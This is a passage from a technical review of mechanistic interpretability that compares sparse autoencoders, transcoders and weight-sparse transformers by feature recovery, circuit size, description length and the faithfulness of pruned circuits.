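A low recovery score is evidence against an SAE only if the reference units are the ones it should find. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are good reference units because they do the computing, and most have clear descriptions. But one concept may be split between several neurons. If two neurons with perpendicular value vectors always fire together at equal strength, a single latent along the sum of those vectors describes them more simply. That latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each vector. A score near 0.7 can therefore come from a reasonable merger as well as from a failure to find the units.

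The test model must also resemble the dense models that people want to understand. The Sparse Transformer has only five layers and was trained only on children's stories, and its layer output is a sum of a few fixed vectors. An SAE that fails under such favourable conditions may well do worse on a dense model, whose activations need not have this form. But the size of the failure may differ. In Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 262,000 latents had a latent with a similar output direction for 93% of one layer's neurons. That transcoder had far more latents than the layer has neurons, whereas the one in the Sparse Transformer test had the same number of latents as its layer has neurons.

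Defenders of SAEs can also reply that a dense model may have no privileged units to recover. In principle, one could rotate every activation vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights that read and write it, and the model would make the same predictions, so the architecture doesn't make any set of directions special. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but a neuron may still have more than one meaning. On this view, an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, and there is no correct set of units to compare it with.

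If the reply is right that many decompositions are equally good, nobody can claim that a particular SAE has listed the model's features, and an auditor can't treat a missing latent as evidence that the model lacks a concept.

### How latents change with seed and size

Retraining an SAE on the same model and data tests whether it converges on one set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, and 42% on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE appeared in no other run.

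Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Dictionary size also changes what a latent means, since a wider SAE may replace one general latent with several specific ones.

This disagreement limits how well SAEs can be recovering a single list of units. If latents from two runs each have a similarity of at least 0.93 with the same true vector, they must have a similarity of at least 0.73 with each other, so two runs that both found the whole list this accurately would share nearly all their latents. Two accurate runs could still disagree if the model has more features than an SAE has latents and each run finds a different subset. Some unmatched latents look like real features. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865,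 but its counterpart in the other run fired on small groups of characters inside words. In the Sparse Transformer test, however, the SAE had one latent for every neuron, so a shortage of latents doesn't explain its low score.

Other disagreements between SAEs may arise because they cover the same space with different sets of directions, as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs were smaller and a match required only similar decoder vectors.

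Removing unstable latents, those that almost never recurred across seeds, raised the model's prediction loss much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents were more often about punctuation and word fragments. Together, though, the unstable latents occupied largely the same subspace in each run. On synthetic data, SAEs likewise recovered the region containing a group of known features without recovering the individual features. Such an SAE would score low on mean-max cosine similarity even though it had captured the region.

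Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from latents that recurred across several runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Researchers could use the same procedure for the dense arm of a comparison, which would make the result depend less on a single seed.

Natively sparse models may also learn different neurons from different seeds, but we can't measure how much from the published Sparse Transformers, because they all share one seed. Such variation would be a different problem from disagreement between SAEs. SAEs that disagree are competing descriptions of the same dense model, whereas sparse models with different neurons are different models, each computing with its own neurons.

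## Circuit size and description length in matched models

Researchers can also compare the two approaches by how much of a model an analyst has to examine to explain one behaviour. Unlike the recovery tests, this comparison doesn't require a list of correct units. Researchers do have to choose whether to count connections, units or bits, which can give quite different answers.

### How the weight-sparse comparison works

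Gao and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, which compared weight-sparse and dense transformers. They trained their models only on Python code generated by two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The data consisted of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels.

The researchers fixed the number of nonzero weights, which they call $L_0$, by keeping only the largest weights after each training step. They kept the same fraction of weights in every matrix. They constrained activations less strictly, allowing about a quarter of them to be nonzero at each location.

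A circuit in these models consists of nodes and edges. A node is an MLP neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must continue a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether earlier code defined the variable as a set or a string. In another, it must open a file for reading or writing, depending on the file's name.

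To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node $i$ a trainable number $\tau_i$ and kept the node only if $\tau_i$ was positive. Training adjusted these numbers to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept}).$$

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. They mean-ablated each deleted node, replacing its activation with its average over the pretraining data. Each circuit had to use the same nodes for every prompt and token position. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 on the correct token.

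Pruning is sensitive to its settings, so the researchers retuned it for each model and task, with 256 runs each time. The dense models therefore got the same search effort as the sparse ones. Pruning with learned switches also produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect.

The final score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks, which keeps one large circuit from dominating the score. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 505.

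### The 16-fold difference

The roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size between the loss-matched models is measured in edges, and it was about the same at every task loss Gao and colleagues tried. Lower task losses required more edges in both models, and they plot circuits with a few hundred to tens of thousands of edges.

They also trained weight-sparse models with about 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and around ten million to a billion weights in total. These models showed the trade-off between readability and capability described earlier. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, partly because a wider model spreads those weights over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

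The dense models were compared without an SAE or transcoder, and Gao and colleagues don't mention one in the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Using channels as nodes probably makes the dense circuits look larger than they need to be. Individual channels of a dense model's residual stream have no special status, so a signal that occupies one direction can spread over hundreds of channels, and the circuit has to include many of them. One sparse autoencoder latent could represent the same signal.

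Counting edges penalises dense models further. Suppose a circuit has ten input channels, ten neurons and ten output channels. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all 20 channels, which gives 200 edges. In a sparse model where each neuron has one input and one output, the same 30 nodes have only 20 edges. The pruning method minimises nodes but the score is based on edges, so part of the 16-fold difference would remain even if both circuits had the same number of nodes. That part is a real difference, since 20 connections are easier to check than 200, but it follows directly from the training constraint.

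### The quote-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe in full. Given Python code such as *print("Circuit sparsity*, the model has to close the string with a double quote rather than a single one.

In the data, an opening bracket and the quote after it form one token. Two neurons in the first MLP combine the embeddings of the single-quote and double-quote versions of this token and write a quote detector and a quote-type signal to the residual stream. The quote detector is positive for both versions, while the quote-type signal is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

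A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies more of the value from tokens whose keys match. This head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the current token. A positive value there favours a closing double quote, and a negative value favours a closing single quote.

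The query is close to a positive constant. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with an exact constant over the whole pretraining distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats, so the constant preserves most but not all of what the query contributes.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the full model. Thirty-two of these edges play no part in closing strings, but an analyst would have to explain them too to understand everything these components do. The researchers are optimistic that someone could trace a circuit with so few surrounding edges without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, whose seven attention channels have 100 edges in total.

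The quote-closing circuit is one of the three simple-looking circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand, and it isn't typical. Circuits in the scaling experiment had hundreds to thousands of edges on average.

### Turning edges into bits

An edge count treats an explanation as finished once someone has listed its connections. Description length instead measures how many bits it takes to state the explanation in full, so it can include everything a reader would need. Picking one item from $M$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 M$ bits. Naming a set of $k$ edges among $N$ candidates therefore takes

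$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k} \text{ bits}.$$

With ten million candidate edges, specifying the nine edges of the quote-closing circuit takes about 191 bits. A hypothetical dense circuit with 16 times as many edges, 144, would take about 2,519 bits, or about 13 times as many. The ratio is smaller for bits because the order of the edges doesn't matter, and ignoring order saves more bits per edge in a longer list. Each edge takes about 21 bits in the short list and 17.5 in the long one.

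A description doesn't need to name each edge, though, because a reader who knows the nodes can find the edges between them in the model's weights. Suppose the 144 dense edges join eight input channels, nine neurons and eight output channels, for a total of 25 nodes. Suppose also that each model has 200,000 candidate nodes, a weight takes eight bits, and a written label for a node takes 100 bits. The table shows how the comparison changes as the description includes more.

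| What the description includes | Sparse circuit | Dense circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 9 | 144 | 16 |
| Bits to name the edges | 191 | 2,519 | 13 |
| Bits to name the nodes and state each weight | 255 | 1,509 | 6 |
| The same, plus a label for each node | 1,455 | 4,009 | 2.8 |

The numbers for the dense circuit are invented, so the last ratio doesn't estimate the real difference. The example does show that labels can make up most of the description length, in which case the number of nodes matters more than the number of edges. The last row also understates the dense model's description length, because it assumes that equally short labels would describe its neurons. A neuron with five unrelated meanings needs a longer label, and some neurons may have no good label.

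The connections may need explanations too. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest test, only 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in the Python model had a short rule that predicted when the weight mattered. A circuit with nine edges can still need a long explanation if its weights have no simple description.

Activation strengths can also add to a circuit's description length. A label such as "inside a double-quoted string" is enough if a node is simply on or off, but not if its activation strength carries information. Gao and colleagues tested this by restricting every node in a circuit to two values and measuring the task loss. This often worked, although the results were noisy. Some nodes needed more than two values, such as one with separate levels for code outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights were generally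 less affected by the restriction, but models with fewer had smaller circuits. Increasing weight sparsity may therefore reduce the bits needed to describe edges, with part of that reduction offset by more detailed descriptions of activations.

Finally, a model's circuits can get smaller while the description of the whole model gets longer. For a model with a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero, stating which weights are nonzero takes about 11.4 million bits, and stating their values at eight bits each takes another 8 million. A dense model with 2.4 million eight-bit weights would need about the same total. Widening a sparse model while keeping $L_0$ fixed makes its circuits smaller, but each doubling of the total number of weights adds about one bit per nonzero weight to the cost of stating which weights are nonzero.

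### The cost of a dictionary

An SAE adds its dictionary of directions to the description, along with the error it leaves behind. *Interpretability as Compression*, a 2024 paper on SAEs, approaches them through the minimum description length principle. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) is one of the works that make bits, rather than the number of active latents, the basis for judging an SAE. The principle favours the explanation with the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. For an SAE, the total over a set of tokens $t$ is

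$$L = L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_t \big[L(z_t) + L(\varepsilon_t)\big],$$

where $z_t$ gives the active latents and their strengths, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error.

A hypothetical SAE illustrates the tradeoff between shorter activation descriptions and the size of the decoder. Each activation vector has 2,000 entries at eight bits each, or 16,000 bits. If 50 of the SAE's 16,384 latents are active, identifying them takes about 486 bits and giving their strengths takes 400, for a total of 886. The decoder takes 262 million bits, and the savings exceed that after about 17,000 tokens if the reconstruction error can be left out.

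If the reader does need the error, the saving is much smaller. Suppose the SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, spread evenly over the entries like random noise. Stating the error to the original precision then takes only about 2,700 fewer bits than stating the whole vector. The latents take 886 bits, so the net saving is about 1,900 bits out of 16,000. An SAE can therefore describe most of an activation in very few bits, but a full description still takes about 14,000.

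This accounting also penalizes the degenerate SAE that has a separate latent for every activation vector. Naming the active latent takes few bits, but the dictionary is as long as the data. A very wide SAE with few active latents approaches this case, so its sparsity alone doesn't make it a better explanation.

In a comparison between architectures, the length that an SAE's dictionary adds to each circuit's description depends on how many behaviours the analyst wants to explain. Counting the whole dictionary toward one quote-closing circuit would make any SAE look very inefficient, but the added length per circuit could become small if thousands of circuits share the dictionary. A model built to be interpretable needs no separate dictionary because its weights already define its units.

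### Splitting the weights themselves

Attribution-based parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to a dense model's weights. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, whose title describes the goal as minimising "mechanistic description length". It writes the weights as a sum of components,

$$W \approx \sum_c P_c,$$

and trains the components to meet three conditions, which Yan and colleagues summarise. The sum has to match the original weights, each input should use few components, and each component should be simple. An attribution, an estimate of how much a component affected the output, determines which components an input uses.

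The description of one prediction is short if it uses few components and each takes few numbers to specify. For example, a matrix that is the outer product of one input direction and one output direction takes $d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}$ numbers instead of $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$. The components are pieces of the model's weights, so if they sum exactly to those weights, using all of them leaves no reconstruction error, but an explanation that uses only some of them can still be wrong.

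VPD, a later method in this family, extends the approach to language models and learns which components to use for each input. Yan and colleagues tested it on one GPT-2 matrix. The original version never came close enough to the dense model's loss for a circuit comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. When they changed the training objective to reconstructing the matrix's output, the loss came close enough to compare circuits.

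### Circuits from latents and neurons

The best-known circuits of SAE latents, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues, are the ones with thousands of nodes mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues put the number of edges in the hundreds of thousands. These edges come from other models and tasks, and they also differ in kind from the nine in the quote-closing circuit. An edge between latents summarises the effect of one direction on another, which can involve many weights, so a latent graph with few edges could hide a lot of computation.

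Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, have produced circuits for production models. These circuits are graphs of how much each latent contributed to others on a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that the connections are noisy when averaged over all inputs, so researchers build a separate graph for each prompt, and that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. By contrast, they describe the weight-sparse circuits as global, since one circuit has to cover every example of a task. A circuit for one prompt can omit anything the prompt doesn't need, so it will usually be smaller than a circuit for the whole task.

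The same caution applies to the activation-sparse model. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the smallest set of MLP neurons that preserved at least 95% of the target token's probability, and found one for 15 of 16 prompts. The set for the sentence about the hungry boy has 11 neurons, and identifying them among the model's 40,960 takes only about 143 bits. But each neuron has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, all potentially nonzero, so the 11 neurons involve 5,632 weights. The circuit also covers only one prompt and leaves attention intact.

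Neurons of ordinary dense models may also form smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' comparison suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace circuits through MLP neurons and report that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. If this holds widely, adding an SAE would do little to shrink a dense model's circuits, and the missing SAE arm would matter less. But the finding covers only MLP neurons, and the dense circuits in Gao and colleagues' study also contain residual channels, where the argument about arbitrary directions applies.

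### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, since they test several post-hoc methods on the same matrix, tasks and pruning procedure. Their own method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, is the one they used to rewrite GPT-2 as products of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. For an input $h$, the output becomes

$$hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot a_i)\, b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ is a row of $B$. Each term is a unit that reads from a few input channels through $a_i$ and writes to a few output channels through $b_i$. The method chooses the two matrices to minimise

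$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B.$$

The expectation runs over activations from a sample of text, so the method spends its limited entries on inputs that actually occur.

#### One matrix of GPT-2

The first test replaced the output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 Small, which maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual channels. The replacements were the modified VPD and transcoders with 3,072 or 12,288 latents. Those used for the main comparison each raised the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats.

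The four tasks were completing a later year in a date range, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, completing a docstring, and choosing a gendered pronoun. Yan and colleagues ranked each method's units by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the correct answer. They kept only the top units to test sufficiency, and removed only those units to test necessity. On all four tasks, Sparse Weight Decomposition reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer units and substantially fewer edges than the transcoders. The pattern was similar on one matrix from each of the Qwen models, which had 0.5 to 27 billion parameters.

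Part of Sparse Weight Decomposition's advantage in edge count comes from how the method is defined. A transcoder latent here has 3,840 weights, one for each of the 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. A Sparse Weight Decomposition with half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix has an average of 1,536 per unit, so its circuit would use 60% fewer edges even if both circuits had the same number of units. The saving in bits is smaller because the description of a sparse unit must also include the positions of its nonzero weights. At eight bits per weight, the sparse unit takes about 16,000 bits and the transcoder latent about 31,000.

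To test how much of the difference comes from sparsity, the researchers also split the matrix exactly into dense units, using either a standard factorisation or random directions. These units reproduced GPT-2's predictions almost perfectly but needed more edges than the sparse units. The gap in unit counts was smaller, and on some tasks the dense units were competitive. Sparse connections therefore account for more of the difference in edges than in units.

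The published exact circuit sizes overstate the sparse method's advantage at matched loss. On the date task, with deleted units set to zero, the sparse method needed 12,303 edges and the smaller transcoder needed 184,320, a 15-fold difference. But the 12,303 edges come from a sparser version that raised GPT-2's loss by 0.0083 nats, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder. The transcoder's edges equal 48 latents with 3,840 weights each, while the sparse method's would correspond to about 16 units of average size, so the difference looks closer to threefold when counted in units.

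The transcoders also replaced only the linear map after the MLP's nonlinear function, whereas a standard transcoder replaces the whole MLP. Yan and colleagues repeated the test on a whole MLP, which is more relevant to how researchers use transcoders, and the results were mixed. Sparse Weight Decomposition often needed fewer edges to reach the same necessity level, but a standard transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and number of units.

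The reported sizes look very different side by side, partly because they count different things.

| Circuit | Reported size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model, closing strings | 12 nodes, 9 weights | One task, whole model |
| Sparse Transformer, hungry-boy sentence | 11 neurons | One prompt, MLP neurons only |
| SAE latents, as described by Gao and colleagues | Thousands of latents, hundreds of thousands of effects | Behaviours in other dense models |
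| Sparse Weight Decomposition, date task | 12,303 weights | One task, one GPT-2 matrix |
| Transcoder, date task | 184,320 weights | One task, one GPT-2 matrix |

Only the last two rows share a model, a task and a definition of an edge, and even they differ in loss.

#### The whole of GPT-2 against a native model

Yan and colleagues also compared their full rewrite of GPT-2 with a natively weight-sparse model of nearly equal loss. This is the most direct published comparison of circuit size between a post-hoc method and a native model. The two models needed broadly similar numbers of edges on the date and pronoun tasks. On the other two tasks, removing the native model's selected units had almost no effect or even improved its answers, while removing circuits from the rewritten GPT-2 still hurt its performance.

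The setup was unfavourable to the native model. Only MLP neurons could enter its circuits, while the rewritten GPT-2 could also use units from attention matrices. Finding the indirect object requires attention to carry a name from earlier in the sentence, so a circuit of MLP neurons may miss the mechanism. The researchers also ranked units by gradients instead of learning which to keep, and Gao and colleagues had found that ranking gives much larger circuits. Finally, they stopped training after 2.9 billion of a planned 5 billion tokens, when 32% of the weights were still nonzero, above the schedule's target of 20%.

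The converted dense model had circuits similar in size to those of a mildly sparse native model on two tasks. This does not establish that it would match the much sparser models behind the 16-fold result. Testing that would require comparing a dense model, its SAE or transcoder version, and a highly sparse model on the same Python tasks, with learned pruning for all three and attention included in every circuit.

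## Whether small circuits reflect what the model computes

A circuit of 12 nodes is easy to read, but it explains the model only if the full model closes strings the same way. Pruning searches for a small set of parts that gives the right answer, and the set it finds may use a method the full model doesn't.

### Sufficient but not necessary circuits

If two neurons can each produce the right word alone, a circuit containing one of them passes the sufficiency test but misses half of the mechanism. Korznikov and colleagues found signs of this in the Sparse Transformer. They ran the two tests described for the hungry-boy sentence on 16 prompts and divided each result by the target word's probability in the full model, $P_0$:

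$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit only}}}{P_0}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{circuit removed}}}{P_0}.$$

A good circuit has $F$ near 1 and $C$ near 0. With 20 neurons per circuit, $F$ averaged 1.01 and the median $C$ was 0.12. Fourteen circuits reached an $F$ of at least 0.95, but only 11 reached a $C$ of 0.2 or less. For the target words "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing the circuit left much of the probability intact, which suggests the model has redundant pathways.

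$F$ can exceed 1 because the neurons outside a circuit may, on balance, lower the word's probability. Such a circuit gets a perfect score on sufficiency even though it leaves out neurons that make the model less likely to predict the word.

When Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes in a weight-sparse circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed. This shows that the model needs those nodes for the task, but they could still do something other than what their labels describe.

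### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter test that also checks whether each part of a circuit represents what the explanation claims. The test swaps activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable and measures whether the model still performs as before.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the results, while node C and the third number don't matter. The explanation permits two kinds of swap:

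- An activation can be replaced by one that should mean the same thing. Node A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced by its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- An activation that shouldn't matter can be replaced by its value on any other input. Node C can take its activation from a randomly chosen example.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run. A more detailed explanation usually allows more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass.

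Redwood Research used resampled activations because mean ablation can set a node to a value it never takes in normal use. Mean ablation also removes variation that the rest of the model normally has to handle.

On a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, an explanation with two claims about its attention heads recovered 88% of performance, and adding a third claim lowered this to 72%. On this scale, 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is its loss with randomly shuffled labels. For induction, in which a model predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text, the first explanation recovered only 35%, but this rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along several more paths.

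An explanation can pass the test and still be wrong. If two features always occur together in the data, the test doesn't show which of them a node detects. An explanation can also pass while omitting the parts of a model that suppress a rule of thumb, if the data contain only cases where the rule works.

One of the developers at Redwood Research later wrote that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. The team soon stopped working on interpretability, partly because of these results. He now recommends judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

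### Why the weight-sparse circuits fall short

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass either part of causal scrubbing. One part requires activations with the same label to be interchangeable, and their experiments with two-valued nodes showed that this held for only some tasks. The other part requires resampling the nodes assumed to be irrelevant. In early tests, this was much harder to pass than mean ablation, which they used instead.

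They argue that this does little harm, because an unnatural value at an ignored node matters only if the circuit depends on that node, and then it should usually hurt performance. Mean ablation would then overstate the size of circuits, which is safer than understating it. It also catches omissions missed by activation patching, another common method, which replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching can't reveal that a circuit lacks the part that copies the name.

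The argument about unnatural values is weaker because the ablations aren't random. Pruning searches thousands of nodes for a combination that gives a low loss, so it can find the rare ablations that help. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each pruned model's output scores to improve the fit, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### A replication that found unfaithful circuits

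A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the weight-sparse experiments on the SimpleStories models and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

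The researcher then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. After a male name the correct next word was "is", and after a female name it was "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes put over 95% probability on these answers, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real version of the task needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit would still look impressively small.

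Pruning also changed how some parts worked. In the original model, an attention head attended from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still gave the right answer because the nodes the head copied from were almost inactive except on names. An analyst reading the circuit would miss how the original model finds the name.

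Other nodes changed meaning after pruning. One responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The clearest failure came from the task with two names. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", referring to Leo. The researcher pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so the model could have fitted the data either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been using something close to the first rule.

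The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs with a low enough task loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right word a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. These circuits got the right answers on the pruning data by using the wrong rule. Including same-gender sentences in that data would probably have prevented this failure, but an analyst won't always know which cases to include.

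#### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before a layer reads it. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct word, for a total of 1, and the whole stream has size 10. The next layer receives a signal of 1/10 = 0.1. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and shrinks the stream to size 1, the signal is still 0.1/1 = 0.1, so the one remaining node seems to have the same effect as all ten.

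The researcher closed the loophole by recording the size used for normalisation in the original model and dividing by that same number in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same task loss. They handled same-gender sentences better than before in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one, so the change did not reliably make the circuits more faithful.

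#### What the replication leaves open

The replication used zero ablation because it usually produced smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuits may have milder versions of these faults.

The researcher also limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm, since the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The 16-fold difference in circuit size relied on pruning both the sparse and the dense model, and either set of circuits could be unfaithful. It would be fairer to repeat the comparison with a pruning method that passes a faithfulness test.

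### Random and adversarial ablation

Researchers who decompose model weights have found a similar problem and propose a different way to ablate. Suppose one node adds 3 to the correct word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning can discard two nodes that each affect it. A graph with thousands of nodes has many such combinations.

Their remedy is to ablate random subsets of the discarded nodes instead of always ablating all of them. If each discarded node is removed with probability one half, then in half of the trials exactly one of the two nodes in the example is removed and the score shifts by 3. A circuit that passes many such trials can't rely on a single cancellation. An adversarial version searches for the subset that does the most damage. Proponents say neither version needs the normalisation fix.

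An unrestricted adversary can also make a faithful circuit fail the test. The discarded nodes contain random noise, and an adversary that chooses a new subset of them for every input can use that noise to push the output away from the right answer. The proponents therefore make it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. A circuit's score depends on how tightly the adversary is restricted, so a comparison between sparse and dense models has to apply the same restriction to both.

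### How the extraction method changes the conclusion

Several circuits can preserve the same behaviour, so a claim about "the" circuit depends on the method used to select it. Sheng and Fu (2026) studied this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers that predict steps in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. For example, given proofs of $p$ and $q$, the model has to produce the command that proves "$p$ and $q$". The task has fixed rules, and Sheng and Fu randomised the names and added irrelevant premises.

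They trained eight-layer models at five sparsity levels, from dense to 90% zero weights, with three seeds per level. They extracted three kinds of circuit from these models: a compact core, a broader graph that also includes the parts that route information, and the smallest graph they found whose loss stayed within a fixed limit.

In one test, researchers checked whether a dense model and a 75% sparse model use the same attention heads. They listed the ten heads with the most circuit connections in each model, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.666, about the value for two lists that share eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

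Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline. This low overlap doesn't prove that the models use different mechanisms. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change a transformer's predictions, so two models could do the same computation in differently numbered heads.

The overlap scores were unreliable, but other conclusions were more stable. The researchers compared groups of models that started reinforcement learning from differently trained versions. The ranking of these groups by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. In a sparse model, they removed the parts that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its simpler steps. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy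 on simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. The extracted circuits therefore contained parts with a specific role.

Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties and what a random baseline would score. The fraction of nonzero weights in their sparsest models was 100 times as large as in those of Gao and colleagues, and they did not test SAEs.

### Transcoders that take shortcuts

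Post-hoc circuits can be unfaithful before any pruning starts, because a transcoder can match a layer's output while computing it differently.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and preliminary note, gives a simple case. A layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, which takes two ReLU neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

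A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder learned a new latent that fires on $p$ and outputs the whole answer. The original layer does nothing special with $p$. The transcoder learned this shortcut because its training rewards having fewer active latents, and the shortcut uses one where the proper method needs three.

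Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the same kind of matrix for real transcoders. In the toy case, the penalty removed the memorising latent, although some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah warns against demanding a perfect match in real models, because part of a layer's Jacobian may be interference from superposition.

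Cross-layer transcoders have more room for shortcuts, since one latent can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that their training encourages them to skip intermediate steps. The demonstration uses a hand-built network with two layers that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes both XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it never activated a second-layer latent. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's circuit therefore gives the second layer no role, although the real network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.

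The sparsity penalty creates this incentive. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length one to each of nine layers. Some versions of the penalty depend on the length of the nine vectors concatenated, which is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If nine separate latents each wrote one of these vectors, their lengths would add up to 9. With a TopK gate, the extra outputs don't count towards sparsity at all.

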